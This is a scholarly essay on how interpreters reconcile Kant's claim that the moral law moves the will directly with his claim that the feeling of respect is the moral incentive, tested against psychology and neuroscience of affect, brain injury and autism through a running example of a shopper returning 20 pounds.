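Kant says that an action has moral worth only if the moral law determines the will directly, without the help of a feeling "of whatever kind". Later in the same chapter of the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he says that respect, which is a feeling, is the only moral incentive. These claims are hard to reconcile. If recognising that the 20 pounds must go back is enough to make the shopper turn round, respect seems unnecessary as an incentive. If it isn't enough, reason needs a feeling to move the will, and Kant has conceded a good deal to Hume.

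Most interpreters choose one of two answers. On the *intellectualist* reading, recognising the law's authority moves people by itself, and the feeling is a by-product. On the *affectivist* reading, recognition comes first but moves people only through the feeling it produces.

Suppose a drug leaves the shopper's judgments intact but blocks every emotional response, noticed or unnoticed, including respect. The shopper still sees that the money belongs to the shop, but has no other motive to return it, such as fear of having been caught on camera. On the intellectualist reading, the shopper could still return the money, whereas on the affectivist reading the shopper would agree that it should go back but do nothing about it. Observing ordinary shoppers can't show which reading is right, because both sides accept Kant's claim that the moral law produces respect in every human being.

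### The case for recognition alone

Andrews Reath, in a 1989 article, and Henry Allison, in a 1990 book, gave the best-known intellectualist accounts. Radhakrishnan's *Feeling and Moral Motivation in Kant* (2023) summarises both as dividing respect into an intellectual and an affective aspect. The intellectual aspect, recognition of the law's supreme authority, does all the motivating. The affective aspect is the law's effect on a person's inclinations, which follows once the law has moved that person.

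Kant's footnote in the *Groundwork* supports this, since he uses "respect" for the law's immediate determination of the will and a person's consciousness of it. Reath also relies on Kant's statement that respect is morality itself, considered subjectively, and is not an incentive to morality. Before discussing incentives in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that pure reason can move the will, basing this on the "fact of reason", people's immediate awareness that the moral law binds them. Reath and Allison infer from this order that the chapter on incentives only describes what this awareness does to people's feelings.

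A passage in Kant's *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) has influenced the debate even more. In it, Kant says that no incentive can determine a free choice "except so far as the human being has incorporated it into his maxim". A maxim is the principle on which a person acts. In the invented scores for the shopper, alarm about the bus reached 8 and attachment to honesty was 7, so the shopper boarded. Kant would say that the alarm can lead to boarding only if the shopper adopts a principle that gives it weight, such as never missing a bus over a small sum, so the scores alone don't determine the choice. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant similarly says that impulses can affect human choice but can't determine it.

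Kant claims that any incentive, including hunger, leads to action only if the person takes it up into a maxim. Many interpreters concluded that respect therefore can't be a force that pushes people into moral action, but the same reasoning would imply that hunger plays no part in eating. Kant's claim rules out feelings that move people without their consent, but it leaves open whether people could act if they had no feeling to take up.

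Jeanine Grenberg, quoted in Sargentis's *Moral Motivation in Kant* (2012), claims that maxims alone cannot be "a sufficient motivation to action for finite rational beings". On her account, a person who takes an incentive into a maxim also gains the force of the feeling behind it. A shopper who adopted the principle of returning other people's money, but had no feeling to draw on, would be unable to act on it.

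### The case for feeling

Several of Kant's passages are hard to read except as affectivists do. Kant says that moral feeling serves "only as an incentive to make this law its maxim", and that people must regard respect "as the incentive to compliance with the law". He also says that the law produces a feeling that helps it to influence the will. Ware asks why the law would need such help if recognising its authority were enough. In 1797, Kant adds that people have a duty to strengthen their moral feeling, which would be strange if the feeling had no effect.

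In notes from his lectures on ethics, Kant likewise tells his students to separate the question of what is morally good from the question of what moves a person to live by it, and says that confusing the two has spoiled everything in moral philosophy. An intellectualist can reply that the lectures came before the *Critique of Practical Reason*, when Kant's view was still changing. In 1781, for example, he thought that without God and a future life the ideas of morality would be "objects of approbation and admiration but not incentives for resolve and realization". By 1785 he had given the role of incentive to respect. Yet throughout these changes, Kant kept looking for something to add to moral judgment that would make people act on it.

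Richard McCarty, the best-known affectivist, agrees with Reath that moral motivation begins with an intellectual recognition. McCarty adds that it also depends on the strength of the feeling this recognition produces. A shopper who clearly sees that they should return the money but boards the bus anyway may have felt too little respect to outweigh the alarm.

Sargentis tries to accommodate the intellectualists' passages by dividing moral motivation into two phases. In the first, the law opposes the shopper's self-love and self-conceit, and so produces respect. In the second, respect moves the shopper to adopt the law as a maxim and return the money. Sargentis thinks that Kant calls the law an incentive because it produces the feeling, and the feeling an incentive because it produces the action. When Kant says that respect is morality itself considered subjectively, he means that the feeling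 is how the law moves people, not a motive they already had.

Sargentis also concludes that Kant was an *externalist*, someone who thinks that moral knowledge does not itself supply the motivation to act on it. Most commentators, including Thomas Nagel, have called Kant an internalist. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. An ordinary externalist thinks that a person could sincerely judge that the money should be returned and have no motivation at all to return it. On Sargentis's reading, Kant thinks that this judgment always produces some respect in a human being, so a person could make the judgment without any respect only in something like the case of the drug.

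### The driver and the police officer

Ware's example of a driver poses a problem for the affectivist view that the feeling of respect moves the will. The driver sees a police officer, decides to slow down, and only then feels frustrated. Without the frustration, the driver would still have slowed down, because the motive was to avoid a fine.

If respect is only the pain of giving up what one wanted, it comes too late in this way. Respect is also uplifting, but the uplift could come too late as well. Ware calls this worry *motivational effect skepticism* and distinguishes it from Hume's doubt that reason can move anyone. Someone with this worry can grant that reason produces feelings and still ask whether those feelings are the right kind to explain why a person acted from duty. Reath can accept the whole comparison, because he thinks the feeling is an after-effect.

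McCarty's talk of strength doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that respect has a strength of 9 and outweighs the shopper's alarm, which has a strength of 8. An equally strong fear of a security camera would get the money back to the till just as reliably, but the shopper would not be acting from duty. An observer may be able to predict from the strength of the feelings which motive will win, but the shopper can't learn from it why respect, unlike the fear, belongs to doing something because it is right.

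Ware therefore takes the agent's own point of view. The driver's frustration is about the lost pleasure, while the decision is about the fine. Humiliation and self-respect, by contrast, are both about the freedom shoppers become aware of when they recognise the law. The self-respect can be present before they decide, because it does not come from having gone without dinner.

The solution puts Ware on the affectivists' side, though with reservations about how they describe the feeling. Ware denies that recognition is sufficient and criticises Reath for attending only to the painful half of respect. But the argument shows only that self-respect is *suited* to move someone from duty, not that nobody could act from duty without it. An intellectualist can agree that the shopper becomes aware of their freedom, but hold that this awareness moves them without any help from the pleasure they take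 in it. Ware's answer depends on Kant's psychology, in which feelings can engage the capacity for desire but thoughts alone can't.

### Respect as a judgment

If respect and the recognition of the moral law were the same thing, the feeling could not come too late to move the will. Janelle DeWitt defends a view of this kind in *Respect for the Moral Law* (2013). DeWitt argues that respect seems contradictory, as both a moral motive and a feeling, only because interpreters assume that feelings have no cognitive content. DeWitt thinks Kant held the opposite view, that an emotion is a judgment of value.

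On this account, an ordinary feeling is a judgment of how well something suits a person's needs as a living creature, while respect is a judgment of how well a way of acting suits their life as a rational being. In DeWitt's example, when a person wills to be truthful, their will gives itself a universal law, which is what a rational will does when it is active. Truthfulness therefore furthers their rational life, and they judge it to be morally good. Such a judgment initiates action, so a shopper who judges in this way that the money should go back needs nothing further to start returning it.

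In *The Feeling of Respect and Morality for the Finite Rational Being*, published online in 2025, Pinzan objects to DeWitt that Kant explicitly denies that moral feeling serves to appraise actions, and says that respect is "not a judgment about an object". Pinzan also complains that DeWitt doesn't require a feeling to have any affective quality, and so has trouble distinguishing it from a cold practical judgment. Alix Cohen, by contrast, proposes that a feeling appraises things only by being pleasant or painful, and isn't about anything until people interpret it. Pinzan thinks a feeling needs both content and an affective quality.

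Anastasia Berg (2021), in *Kant on Moral Respect*, argues that both camps are wrong to treat respect as an effect of the law's determining the will, because respect *is* the will's being determined by the law. Pinzan replies that, later in the sentence Berg relies on, Kant describes respect as the effect of the law on the subject. This reply is not decisive, because Berg could say that the law's effect on the subject is to determine the subject's will. Respect would then be both an effect of the law and identical with the determination of the will.

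Guevara similarly argues in *Kant's Theory of Moral Motivation* that the feelings in respect are the affective side of recognising the law, as this occurs in beings with both reason and senses. *Jenseits von Affektivismus und Intellektualismus* ("Beyond Affectivism and Intellectualism") likewise treats respect as a structure of the will with rational and emotional dimensions, so that both traditional readings are true.

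These proposals remove the problem of timing, but they make the drug harder to imagine. If Guevara is right, the drug can't block the feeling and leave the recognition unchanged. An opponent will say that we can easily imagine someone who knows what morality requires and is quite unmoved. Guevara would have to say that this person doesn't fully recognise the law, and would need evidence for this other than their being unmoved.

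### Respect as a prompt to desire

Walschots distinguishes recognition, feeling and desire, and gives each a different role. The explanation depends on the word "incentive", which Kant took from Alexander Gottlieb Baumgarten (1714–1762), whose *Metaphysics* he used as a textbook. Baumgarten used the term for the mental states that give rise to desires, and called them *impelling causes*. An impelling cause encourages an effect without making it inevitable, much as rain encourages people to take the bus.

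Baumgarten took these causes to be thoughts of something good or bad. He held that a person weighs them and always desires whatever comes out best. Kant, as Walschots reads him, gave this role to feelings and denied that they lead automatically to action. The shopper recognises that the money must go back, and this inevitably produces respect. Respect then prompts a desire to return the money, but the shopper still has to choose to act on it.

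This account gives respect a role in moving the will and is consistent with the claim about maxims. In Kant's vocabulary, to desire something is already to try to bring it about, and wanting something without acting is only a wish. The choice therefore comes after the feeling and before the desire. Respect makes returning the money a serious option, and the shopper chooses it by adopting the corresponding maxim.

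One difficulty is that Kant says respect is neither pleasure nor pain, while he usually explains desire by pleasure. A possible reply appears in notes from his lectures on metaphysics, where he says that "satisfaction and dissatisfaction" would be a better name for the faculty of feeling, since the understanding is often dissatisfied with what most pleases the senses. A harder difficulty is that two shoppers might feel the same respect and the same wish for dinner, and only one of them might go back. Hume would look for a difference in their characters. Kant says only that they chose differently, because he thinks nobody can explain a free choice. Kolomý (2025), in *La facultad de apetecer kantiana y el caso del placer*, returns to these questions and uses remarks scattered through Kant's works to work out how feeling, incentive and desire are related.

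Even if moral action springs from a desire, Walschots finds only a trivial resemblance between Kant's psychology and that of the British sentimentalist Francis Hutcheson. Hutcheson thought that human nature gives people two ultimate desires, for their own happiness and for other people's, and that reason can find means to these ends but can't add a third. Kant thought that reason can add the desire to do what is right, which does not exist until a person recognises a duty. In this respect it is what Nagel calls a motivated desire.

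The two desires also have different objects. If the shop belongs to a chain so large that 20 pounds will never make anyone better or worse off, Hutcheson's benevolent shopper, who wants other people to be happy, has little reason to walk back. Kant's shopper still wants to return the money as an end in itself. Walschots thinks only a desire of Kant's kind can explain how people obey an unconditional requirement. If people could act only on desires they already had, every "ought" would depend on what they happened to want.

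### Respect as a condition of morality

Radhakrishnan thinks interpreters have mistaken the question Kant was answering. Kant was looking for the supreme principle of morality, which must both tell people what is right and be able to move them to do it. The moral law can easily tell people what is right, but there are two reasons to doubt that it can move them. It is purely formal, so it gives them nothing to want, and they have needs and inclinations whose pull they feel first. Unless reason can produce a feeling that counteracts that pull, the law can't be the supreme principle for beings like us.

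On this reading, moral feeling is a necessary condition of morality in human beings, and the chapter on incentives completes Kant's proof that pure reason can move the will. Radhakrishnan points out that Kant sets out to show what the law *must* produce in the mind, not merely what it does produce. Patrick Frierson, by contrast, reads the chapter as empirical psychology and thinks the rest of Kant's philosophy would be unaffected if he had never written it.

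Radhakrishnan objects that observation could show only that people generally feel respect, while Kant needs to show that everyone does. The same objection applies to Grenberg's later work, in which people gain access to the moral law by attending to a familiar and painful conflict between duty and happiness. Even if everyone who looked inward found this conflict, that would not show that every finite rational being must experience it.

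The argument implies that if the moral law binds all human beings, they must all be capable of moral feeling. A critic who thinks that some people lack this capacity will conclude, by the same argument, that the law doesn't bind everyone. Kant tries to avoid this conclusion by saying that a person without any moral feeling would be morally dead, but that doesn't show that no such people exist.

Pinzan thinks feeling is involved even earlier, in recognising the law's authority. The fact of reason makes people aware of a principle, but Pinzan thinks that beings with inclinations need respect to see that this principle outranks what they want. The evidence is a late passage in which Kant says that a person must have respect for the law within them "in order to even think of any duty whatsoever". If this is right, the intellectualists' starting point already includes a feeling, and the drugged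 shopper would not agree that they must return the money. They might know that it belongs to the shop and that a rule requires them to return it, but the rule would have no more authority for them than the rules of a game they weren't playing.

In *Accessing the Moral Law through Feeling*, Ware disputes a similar claim by Grenberg, who argues that a fact of reason must force itself on people, and that people must feel whatever forces itself on them. Ware replies that Kant uses "fact" to mean only that moral consciousness is actual. Pinzan's claim is also hard to reconcile with Kant's statement that moral feeling provides no knowledge. Pinzan can answer that people learn nothing about objects through respect, only how the law relates to their own desires and reason.

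### With the feeling and without it

The readings give different answers to whether concern for moral reasons is itself a feeling.

| Reading | What moves the shopper | Is it a feeling? | Would the drugged shopper go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reath, early Allison | Recognition of the law's authority | Only as a motivational state | Possibly |
| McCarty, Sargentis | A feeling that recognition produces | Yes, an affective state | No |
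| Ware | Self-respect | Yes, an affective state, described as a felt episode | No |
| DeWitt | A judgment of value | Yes, an affective state, perhaps with no felt quality | Yes, if the drug removes only the felt quality |
| Berg, Guevara | A decision or recognition that is itself affective | Yes, an affective state | No, because the drug would block that too |
| Walschots | A desire that respect prompts | The desire is a motivational state, and respect an affective one | No |
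| Radhakrishnan | A feeling that reason must produce in human beings | Yes, an affective state | No |
| Pinzan | A feeling that also reveals the law's authority | Yes, an affective state with a felt quality | No, and they would not fully grasp the duty |

The affectivists have the better argument about what Kant meant. Kant says often and plainly that respect is an incentive to action, and the passages that seem to support the intellectualists can be explained in other ways. When he says that the law must determine the will directly, he is excluding feelings that exist before a person recognises the law. When he says that people must take incentives into their maxims, he is protecting their freedom to choose between incentives. Walschots reports that scholars now overwhelmingly agree that feelings and desires contribute to moral action in Kant, and disagree mainly about how. The claim that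 neuroscience favours Hume over Kant therefore applies mainly to the intellectualist reading of Kant.

Even so, the feeling is not part of what makes an action right, and Kant doesn't think that every conceivable rational being would need it. He says that respect presupposes senses and inclinations, so a being without them could not have it. Such a being would need no incentive, because nothing in it would resist the law. The shopper needs respect because their wishes to have dinner and catch a bus can conflict with the law.

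## Experiments and brain injuries that separate feeling from motivation

No known drug blocks every emotional response while leaving judgment intact, so nobody can test whether the drugged shopper would return the 20 pounds. But psychologists have tried to trigger emotional reactions that people don't notice, and neurologists have studied patients whose brain injuries weakened their feelings or motivation but largely spared their intelligence.

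Three kinds of finding would bear on Hume and Kant. First, people might act on an emotional reaction without feeling it. Shoppers who report feeling nothing could then be right and still have acted from affect. Hume, as Qu reads him, would have to give up the claim that people always feel their calm passions faintly, but many modern Humeans would welcome the result. Second, someone might act on a reason with no affective state at all, noticed or unnoticed. This would refute the view that concern for reasons is always affective, and would support Reath's claim that recognising a moral requirement is enough to move people. Third, someone might sincerely judge that they ought to do something and have no motivation to do it, which would show that recognition is not enough.

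The absence of affect is the hardest of these to establish. Self-reports miss affect that people don't notice. Researchers therefore often measure skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. But this indicates arousal, not whether the person finds something good or bad.

### Faces too brief to see

The best-known evidence that affect can go unnoticed comes from an experiment with a soft drink. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, asked 39 undergraduates how thirsty they were and then had them classify eight faces on a screen as male or female. Just before each one, a hidden face appeared for 16 milliseconds, which was happy for some participants and angry or neutral for others. Everyone then poured and drank as much as they wanted from a pitcher of lemon-lime drink,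 while the experimenters secretly recorded the amounts. Participants also rated how pleasant they felt, either before or after drinking.

The hidden faces made a difference only to thirsty people. The estimates for participants well above average in thirst were:

| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured (ml) | 37 | 58 | 79 |
| Amount drunk (ml) | 12 | 29 | 46 |
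| Mood (from −5 to 5) | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

These participants drank almost four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. They rated their mood slightly worse after happy faces, but the difference could easily be chance. When they later had to pick which of two faces had just flashed up, they were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

In a second study, 29 students took one sip of the drink and then rated it. Among those who rated it immediately, very thirsty students would pay 38 cents a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. Their answers to a questionnaire with 20 mood words, such as "irritable" and "inspired", showed no reliable difference in how they felt.

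If these results are sound, an affective state can change what people do without being felt. But the samples were small. In the first study, an average of 13 people saw each kind of face, and the effect disappeared when participants went through a second round with the opposite expression. Winkielman and colleagues also accept that their scales may have missed changes in mood.

Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) later repeated part of the work in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*. They showed 50 students both happy and angry faces, for either 10 or 200 milliseconds. The students again drank more after happy faces, especially if they were thirsty, and again reported no change in mood. But the difference in drinking was much smaller than before. With the 10-millisecond faces, students drank an average of 34 grams after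 happy expressions and 27 after angry ones. The effect on how much they poured was too weak to rule out chance. Winkielman and Gogolushko call their conclusion about mood "very tentative", because showing that the faces left people's feelings unchanged would take a much larger sample.

Other researchers doubt that unseen faces cause emotional reactions at all. Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021) criticises the 1993 experiments by Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc that inspired much of this research. Those experiments had few participants and suspiciously neat results, and the critic tried and failed to get similar effects with pictures of beaches and dirty toilets. *Affective Processing Requires Awareness* (2015), by Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues, bases its conclusion on five experiments with 178 people. The researchers asked participants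 on every trial how clearly they had seen the picture, whereas most earlier researchers had tested awareness in a separate session afterwards. Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer disputed that conclusion in *Affective processing does not require awareness* (2020), and Wentura and colleagues were still arguing about the method in 2025.

One strict test favours the doubters. *Remaking "The Unconscious" Paradigm, Act I* adjusted the pictures for each participant until that person could not perceive them. The pictures then had no effect on heart rate, skin conductance, facial expression, behaviour or reported feelings, and the statistical analysis gave positive evidence that there was no effect. Unseen stimuli may still influence people in other ways. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* tested six people repeatedly and found that arrows they couldn't identify affected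 the responses of three of them, though arrows are not emotional stimuli.

This dispute matters less for the shopper example, because the shopper saw the money and, if anything went unnoticed, it was the shopper's own reaction to it. Winkielman and Gogolushko's experiment with faces shown for 200 milliseconds is closer to this case, because participants could see the faces and drank more after the happy ones without reporting a better mood. There could therefore still be evidence for unnoticed affect even if unseen faces have no effect, but it would rest on a single modest experiment and a failure to detect changes in mood.

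The faces may have changed people's thoughts rather than their emotional reactions. A smile might bring good things to mind, so that a thirsty person expects to enjoy the drink. Winkielman and colleagues reply that thirst strengthened the effect while hunger did not, and that the faces changed how much people wanted the drink but not how sweet they found it. This is some evidence of an emotional reaction, but other researchers explain similar results without one. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (2025) reviews experiments in which sad faces, flashed for 26 milliseconds during a mental task, made people's hearts and blood vessels respond as if they were working harder. The reviewers think the faces did this by activating people's knowledge about sadness, without needing to make anyone sad.

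### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, one of the psychologists behind the drink experiment, distinguishes "liking" something, the pleasure reaction it sets off, from "wanting" it, the pull it exerts on behaviour. The classic evidence comes from rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger important to the brain's reward system. These rats will starve in front of a full bowl unless someone feeds them, yet they lick their lips as healthy rats do when sugar water reaches their tongues. They apparently still like the sugar but no longer want it enough to go and get it.

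In *What is an unconscious emotion* (2003), Berridge and Winkielman presented reactions to hidden faces as a case of unconscious liking. The later drink experiment fits unconscious wanting better. Thirsty students who had seen happy faces asked for about half a cup more to drink, while those who had seen angry faces asked for a sip or two. Yet the two groups found the drink equally delicious.

Berridge's distinction suggests that an affective state's two functions, marking something as good or bad and preparing a response, can occur separately. The shopper might feel drawn back to the till without taking even unconscious pleasure in the thought of the money being there. Such a shopper would not want to return the money on the pleasure-based theory of desire, but clearly would on the most widely held theory. Sinhababu's evidence for a desire, which includes impatience in the queue and attention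 to the till, might then support conflicting conclusions about whether the shopper has one.

Grip strength is another way to measure wanting. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) let people win money by squeezing a handle, and sometimes showed the sum at stake too briefly for them to report it. People squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not say how much was on offer. This suggests that people can match their effort to a reward without being able to cite the amount as their reason.

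### Reasoning well and choosing badly

Surgery for a tumour damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, in a man known as EVR. He remained intelligent, but Jasser (2017) recounts in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* that EVR took two hours to get ready for work, spent some whole days shaving and washing his hair, and couldn't keep a job.

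Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested EVR's social reasoning in 1991. He could think of ways to handle awkward situations, foresee their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people. After listing a series of things a person might do, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio suspected that such patients had lost an emotional response. *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically* (Damasio, Tranel and Damasio, 1990) found that the patients' bodies responded normally to a loud noise but not to socially meaningful stimuli. The patients could therefore still produce a bodily response, but the meaning of a situation no longer triggered it.

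Patients with ventromedial damage showed a similar pattern in a card game. Players choose from four decks, two of which pay more but carry much larger penalties. Healthy players start with the high-paying decks and then learn to avoid them, while the patients keep choosing them. Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes Following Damage to Prefrontal Cortex*, found that the patients' skin conductance did not rise in anticipation of the outcomes. They took such anticipatory responses to reflect signals that mark options as good or bad before people choose. They describe the missing responses as a correlate of the patients' indifference to the future, which leaves open whether one causes the other.

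Damasio suggests that these patients still care about rewards and punishments but prefer whatever reward is immediate. They seem to have lost what Hume called strength of mind while keeping much of their knowledge about what will happen to them.

### Whether the patients judge without being moved

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks such patients refute *internalism*, the view that anyone who believes an action is right necessarily has some motivation to do it. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational* (2003), she describes the patients as "walking counterexamples", because they have normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them. An internalist could say that moral beliefs motivate only people who are thinking and functioning normally. Roskies replies that this makes the claim too weak to be interesting.

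If Roskies is right, the case is also a problem for Kant, who thought that recognising a duty always produces some respect. It is compatible with the Humean theory, which treats belief and desire as separate.

Jeanette Kennett, who argues that autistic people's moral motivation favours Kant, responded with Cordelia Fine in *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. Roskies (2006) lists their doubts in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*. The patients may lack moral concepts, they may use words like "wrong" only to report what other people call wrong, or they may have some moral motivation after all.

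Roskies has a good answer to the doubt about concepts. Roskies proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. Similarly, people with damage to the hippocampus, which is needed to form memories, can't learn new facts about their lives but still remember many old ones. Evidence from childhood injuries supports the proposal. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, by Anderson, Damasio, Bechara and their colleagues, describes two patients injured early in life. Unlike people injured as adults, these two reasoned badly about social and moral questions. Feeling may therefore be necessary for learning what morality is, even if adults can later apply what they learned without much feeling.

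Roskies also answers Michael Cholbi, who suggested that the patients merely reason from moral assumptions they don't believe. A patient could infer in this way that if it is wrong to enslave people, it is wrong to sell them. But to answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" as healthy people do, the patient also needs an opinion about whether slavery is wrong.

The doubt about motivation is harder to dismiss. Having an opinion about slavery is different from judging "I ought to take this money back now". EVR could list the options and still not know what to do, which suggests that he often failed to reach a judgment about what he ought to do now. If so, he wasn't someone who saw what he had to do and was unmoved.

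The patients' knowledge may not be fully intact either. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine with damage higher up and further to the side of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial patients were worse than the volunteers at interpreting other people's nonverbal expressions of emotion. A patient may fail to help a cashier because they can't see that the cashier is alarmed, rather than because they know it and are unmoved.

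Jasser raises a different objection, that the evidence concerns everything people judge they ought to do, moral or not. EVR's wasted mornings broke no moral rule, the card game tests whether people look after their own interests, and these patients fail to do what is prudent as often as they fail to do what is right. This doesn't answer Roskies's argument against internalism, because a moral belief that fails to motivate is a counterexample even if beliefs about prudence fail too. But it suggests that concern for reasons may be a single capacity, so that an injury can weaken concern for moral and prudential reasons together. Kant's respect responds only to moral requirements, so losing it would not explain why EVR neglected his own interests.

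### Acting only when told

The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. After damage to them on both sides, some people develop *auto-activation deficit*. They do almost nothing when left alone, but they act when someone prompts them.

*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared 13 such patients with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication for it. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a handle. In the other, participants could win various amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance to see whether the money produced an emotional response.

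The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, so they were physically able to squeeze harder. Their skin also responded to the money in the same way. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not squeeze harder when more money was at stake. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the injury disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

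The result separates two things that Hume distinguished, the disturbance a passion causes and the passion's strength. Skin conductance is a crude measure of disturbance, and grip force is a crude measure of strength. These patients seem to react to money in the ordinary way, but their passion for it has hardly any strength. Hume could describe such patients, but they make it harder to say that reacting to something as good is already part of being moved to get it.

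Depression can also weaken the effect of a reward without removing the effect of emotion. *Why Don't You Try Harder* found that emotional arousal made depressed patients squeeze harder but the prospect of money did not. The patients felt they had made more effort for larger sums, although they hadn't squeezed any harder. They evidently hadn't lost all motivation, unlike the depressed people Humeans often cite.

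*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient who became profoundly apathetic after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia. Rewards had little effect on his decisions in tasks that measured eye movements, but dopamine treatment restored their effect. He presumably learned nothing new from the treatment about what was worth having, so knowing about a reward can't have been enough to move him before. A Humean will say that the treatment strengthened a desire, while a rationalist can say that it repaired the process by which reasons normally lead to action.

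In *Incentive valence differentially engages open- and closed-loop basal ganglia circuits during movement initiation*, Dundon, Rizor and colleagues (2026) report that attractive and unpleasant incentives engage different circuits when people start to move. If so, the shopper's wish to return the money and fear of missing the bus might not compete on the single scale that the invented scores assume.

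### Whether following an instruction is acting for a reason

If patients with auto-activation deficit can act on instructions without being moved by any desire of their own, they might seem to support the intellectualist reading of Kant. A patient might squeeze a handle only because the experimenter asked, and for no reward.

The patients matched their grip to several levels of force when instructed, so they must have understood what the experimenter wanted. It is natural to say that they squeezed because they had been asked to, and that the request was their motivating reason. Their problem would then be that requests motivate them while other reasons, such as winning money, do not. If the instruction instead triggered the squeeze as a reflex, they did not act for a reason at all.

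A person can understand a request and still not care about reasons. Warren Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees responds to his surroundings in an orderly way, but that doesn't amount to concern for reasons. Someone who cared about reasons would stop squeezing once they learned that the experiment was over, and would refuse an instruction to hurt somebody. Schmidt and colleagues had no need to test for this, so their results don't show whether the patients were weighing the request or merely carrying it out.

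The results also don't show that the patients acted without affect. They may have wanted to be helpful, or found it slightly uncomfortable to ignore a doctor. The experiment recorded skin conductance to find out how patients evaluated money, not whether they cared about pleasing the experimenter. Even a flat reading during the instructed task would not have ruled out a calm wish to cooperate, which is the sort of motive Hume would expect to cause little disturbance.

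Suppose the shopper had this condition. They might stand outside the shop holding the 20 pounds, know that it belonged to the shop and find the thought of keeping it unpleasant, and still not move. If a friend said "Take it back", they might go at once. This case would be awkward for Kant, who thought the moral law binds people because their own reason imposes it. Here the shopper would act on another person's demand after failing to act on their own. Kant could reply that the injury prevented the shopper from acting, as a broken leg would, and so has no bearing on whether they respected the law. That reply is fair, but the comparison with a leg isn't exact, because the shopper can walk when someone tells them to.

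### Whether the neuroscience favours Hume

In 2010, Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols concluded that the theories of moral motivation that best fit the evidence about the brain "owe much more to Hume or Aristotle than to Kant". Their reason is that moral behaviour "does not appear to be under the control of cognitive states alone" (both passages quoted in Walschots 2024, *Incentives of the Mind*). It also seems to need desire, which Schroeder connects with the brain's reward system. Aristotle's view fits this evidence because he thought that virtue involves well-trained desires and feelings as well as good judgment.

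Walschots replies that this argument counts only against an intellectualist reading of Kant. On Walschots's own reading, moral action depends on recognition, respect and desire, so damage to the systems behind feeling or desire should interfere with moral action on Kant's account as well as Hume's.

This is a good defence, but the patients still cause difficulties for this reading of Kant. If people with ventromedial damage recognise their duties and feel nothing, then recognition doesn't always produce respect. Kant would have to say either that they don't fully recognise their duties, as Pinzan's reading suggests, or that their feeling is too faint to detect. The patients with auto-activation deficit raise a different problem. Walschots holds that a feeling can prompt a desire without making it inevitable, which fits people who respond emotionally to money and don't try to win it. But on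 Walschots's reading of Kant, a free choice determines whether the feeling leads to a desire, whereas in these patients the state of their basal ganglia seems to determine it.

These findings also support Hume less than Schroeder, Roskies and Nichols suggest. The evidence makes it likely that people need something like desire to act, and nobody has yet found a person who acts on reasons with no affective state at all. Nagel and the affectivist Kant can accept both points. They disagree with Hume about where the desire comes from, and a scan showing the shopper's reward system responding to the thought of returning the money would not settle that. On either account, an injury that abolished this response would stop the shopper from returning the money.

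## Whether autistic moral motivation still counts against Hume

Kennett's argument against Hume concerns autistic people who often seem very keen to do the right thing, although they find other people's feelings hard to read. They differ from EVR and the patients with auto-activation deficit, who did less than they had reason to do. Kennett limited the argument to "high-functioning" autistic people, a label clinicians used for those without an intellectual disability, so it doesn't cover everyone with the diagnosis.

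### Psychopaths and autistic people

Kennett reaches a Kantian conclusion by comparing these people with psychopaths:

1. Psychopaths lack empathy, and so do autistic people.
2. Psychopaths have no moral concern, but many autistic people do.
3. Therefore people can have moral concern without empathy, and a lack of empathy cannot by itself explain why psychopaths are amoral.
4. What these autistic people have and psychopaths lack is reverence for reason, a readiness to treat such things as other people's interests as reasons.
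5. Therefore reverence for reason is the core moral motive, as Kant thought, and empathy is not.

Scholten van Aschat (2025), in *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’*, reviews Kennett's evidence for the second step. Autistic people tend to keep to moral norms, dislike any mismatch between their principles and their conduct, and are willing to change their behaviour once someone explains that they have hurt others. Psychopaths seem untroubled by such things. Dineen (2018), in *Kant, emotion and autism*, quotes Kennett's description of how autistic people can work out moral rules through "patient explicit enquiry, reliance on testimony and inference from past situations". An autistic shopper might not notice from the cashier's face that something was wrong, but would still return the 20 pounds because it belonged to the shop. If a friend later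 explained that cashiers get into trouble when the till is short, the shopper might start counting change before leaving.

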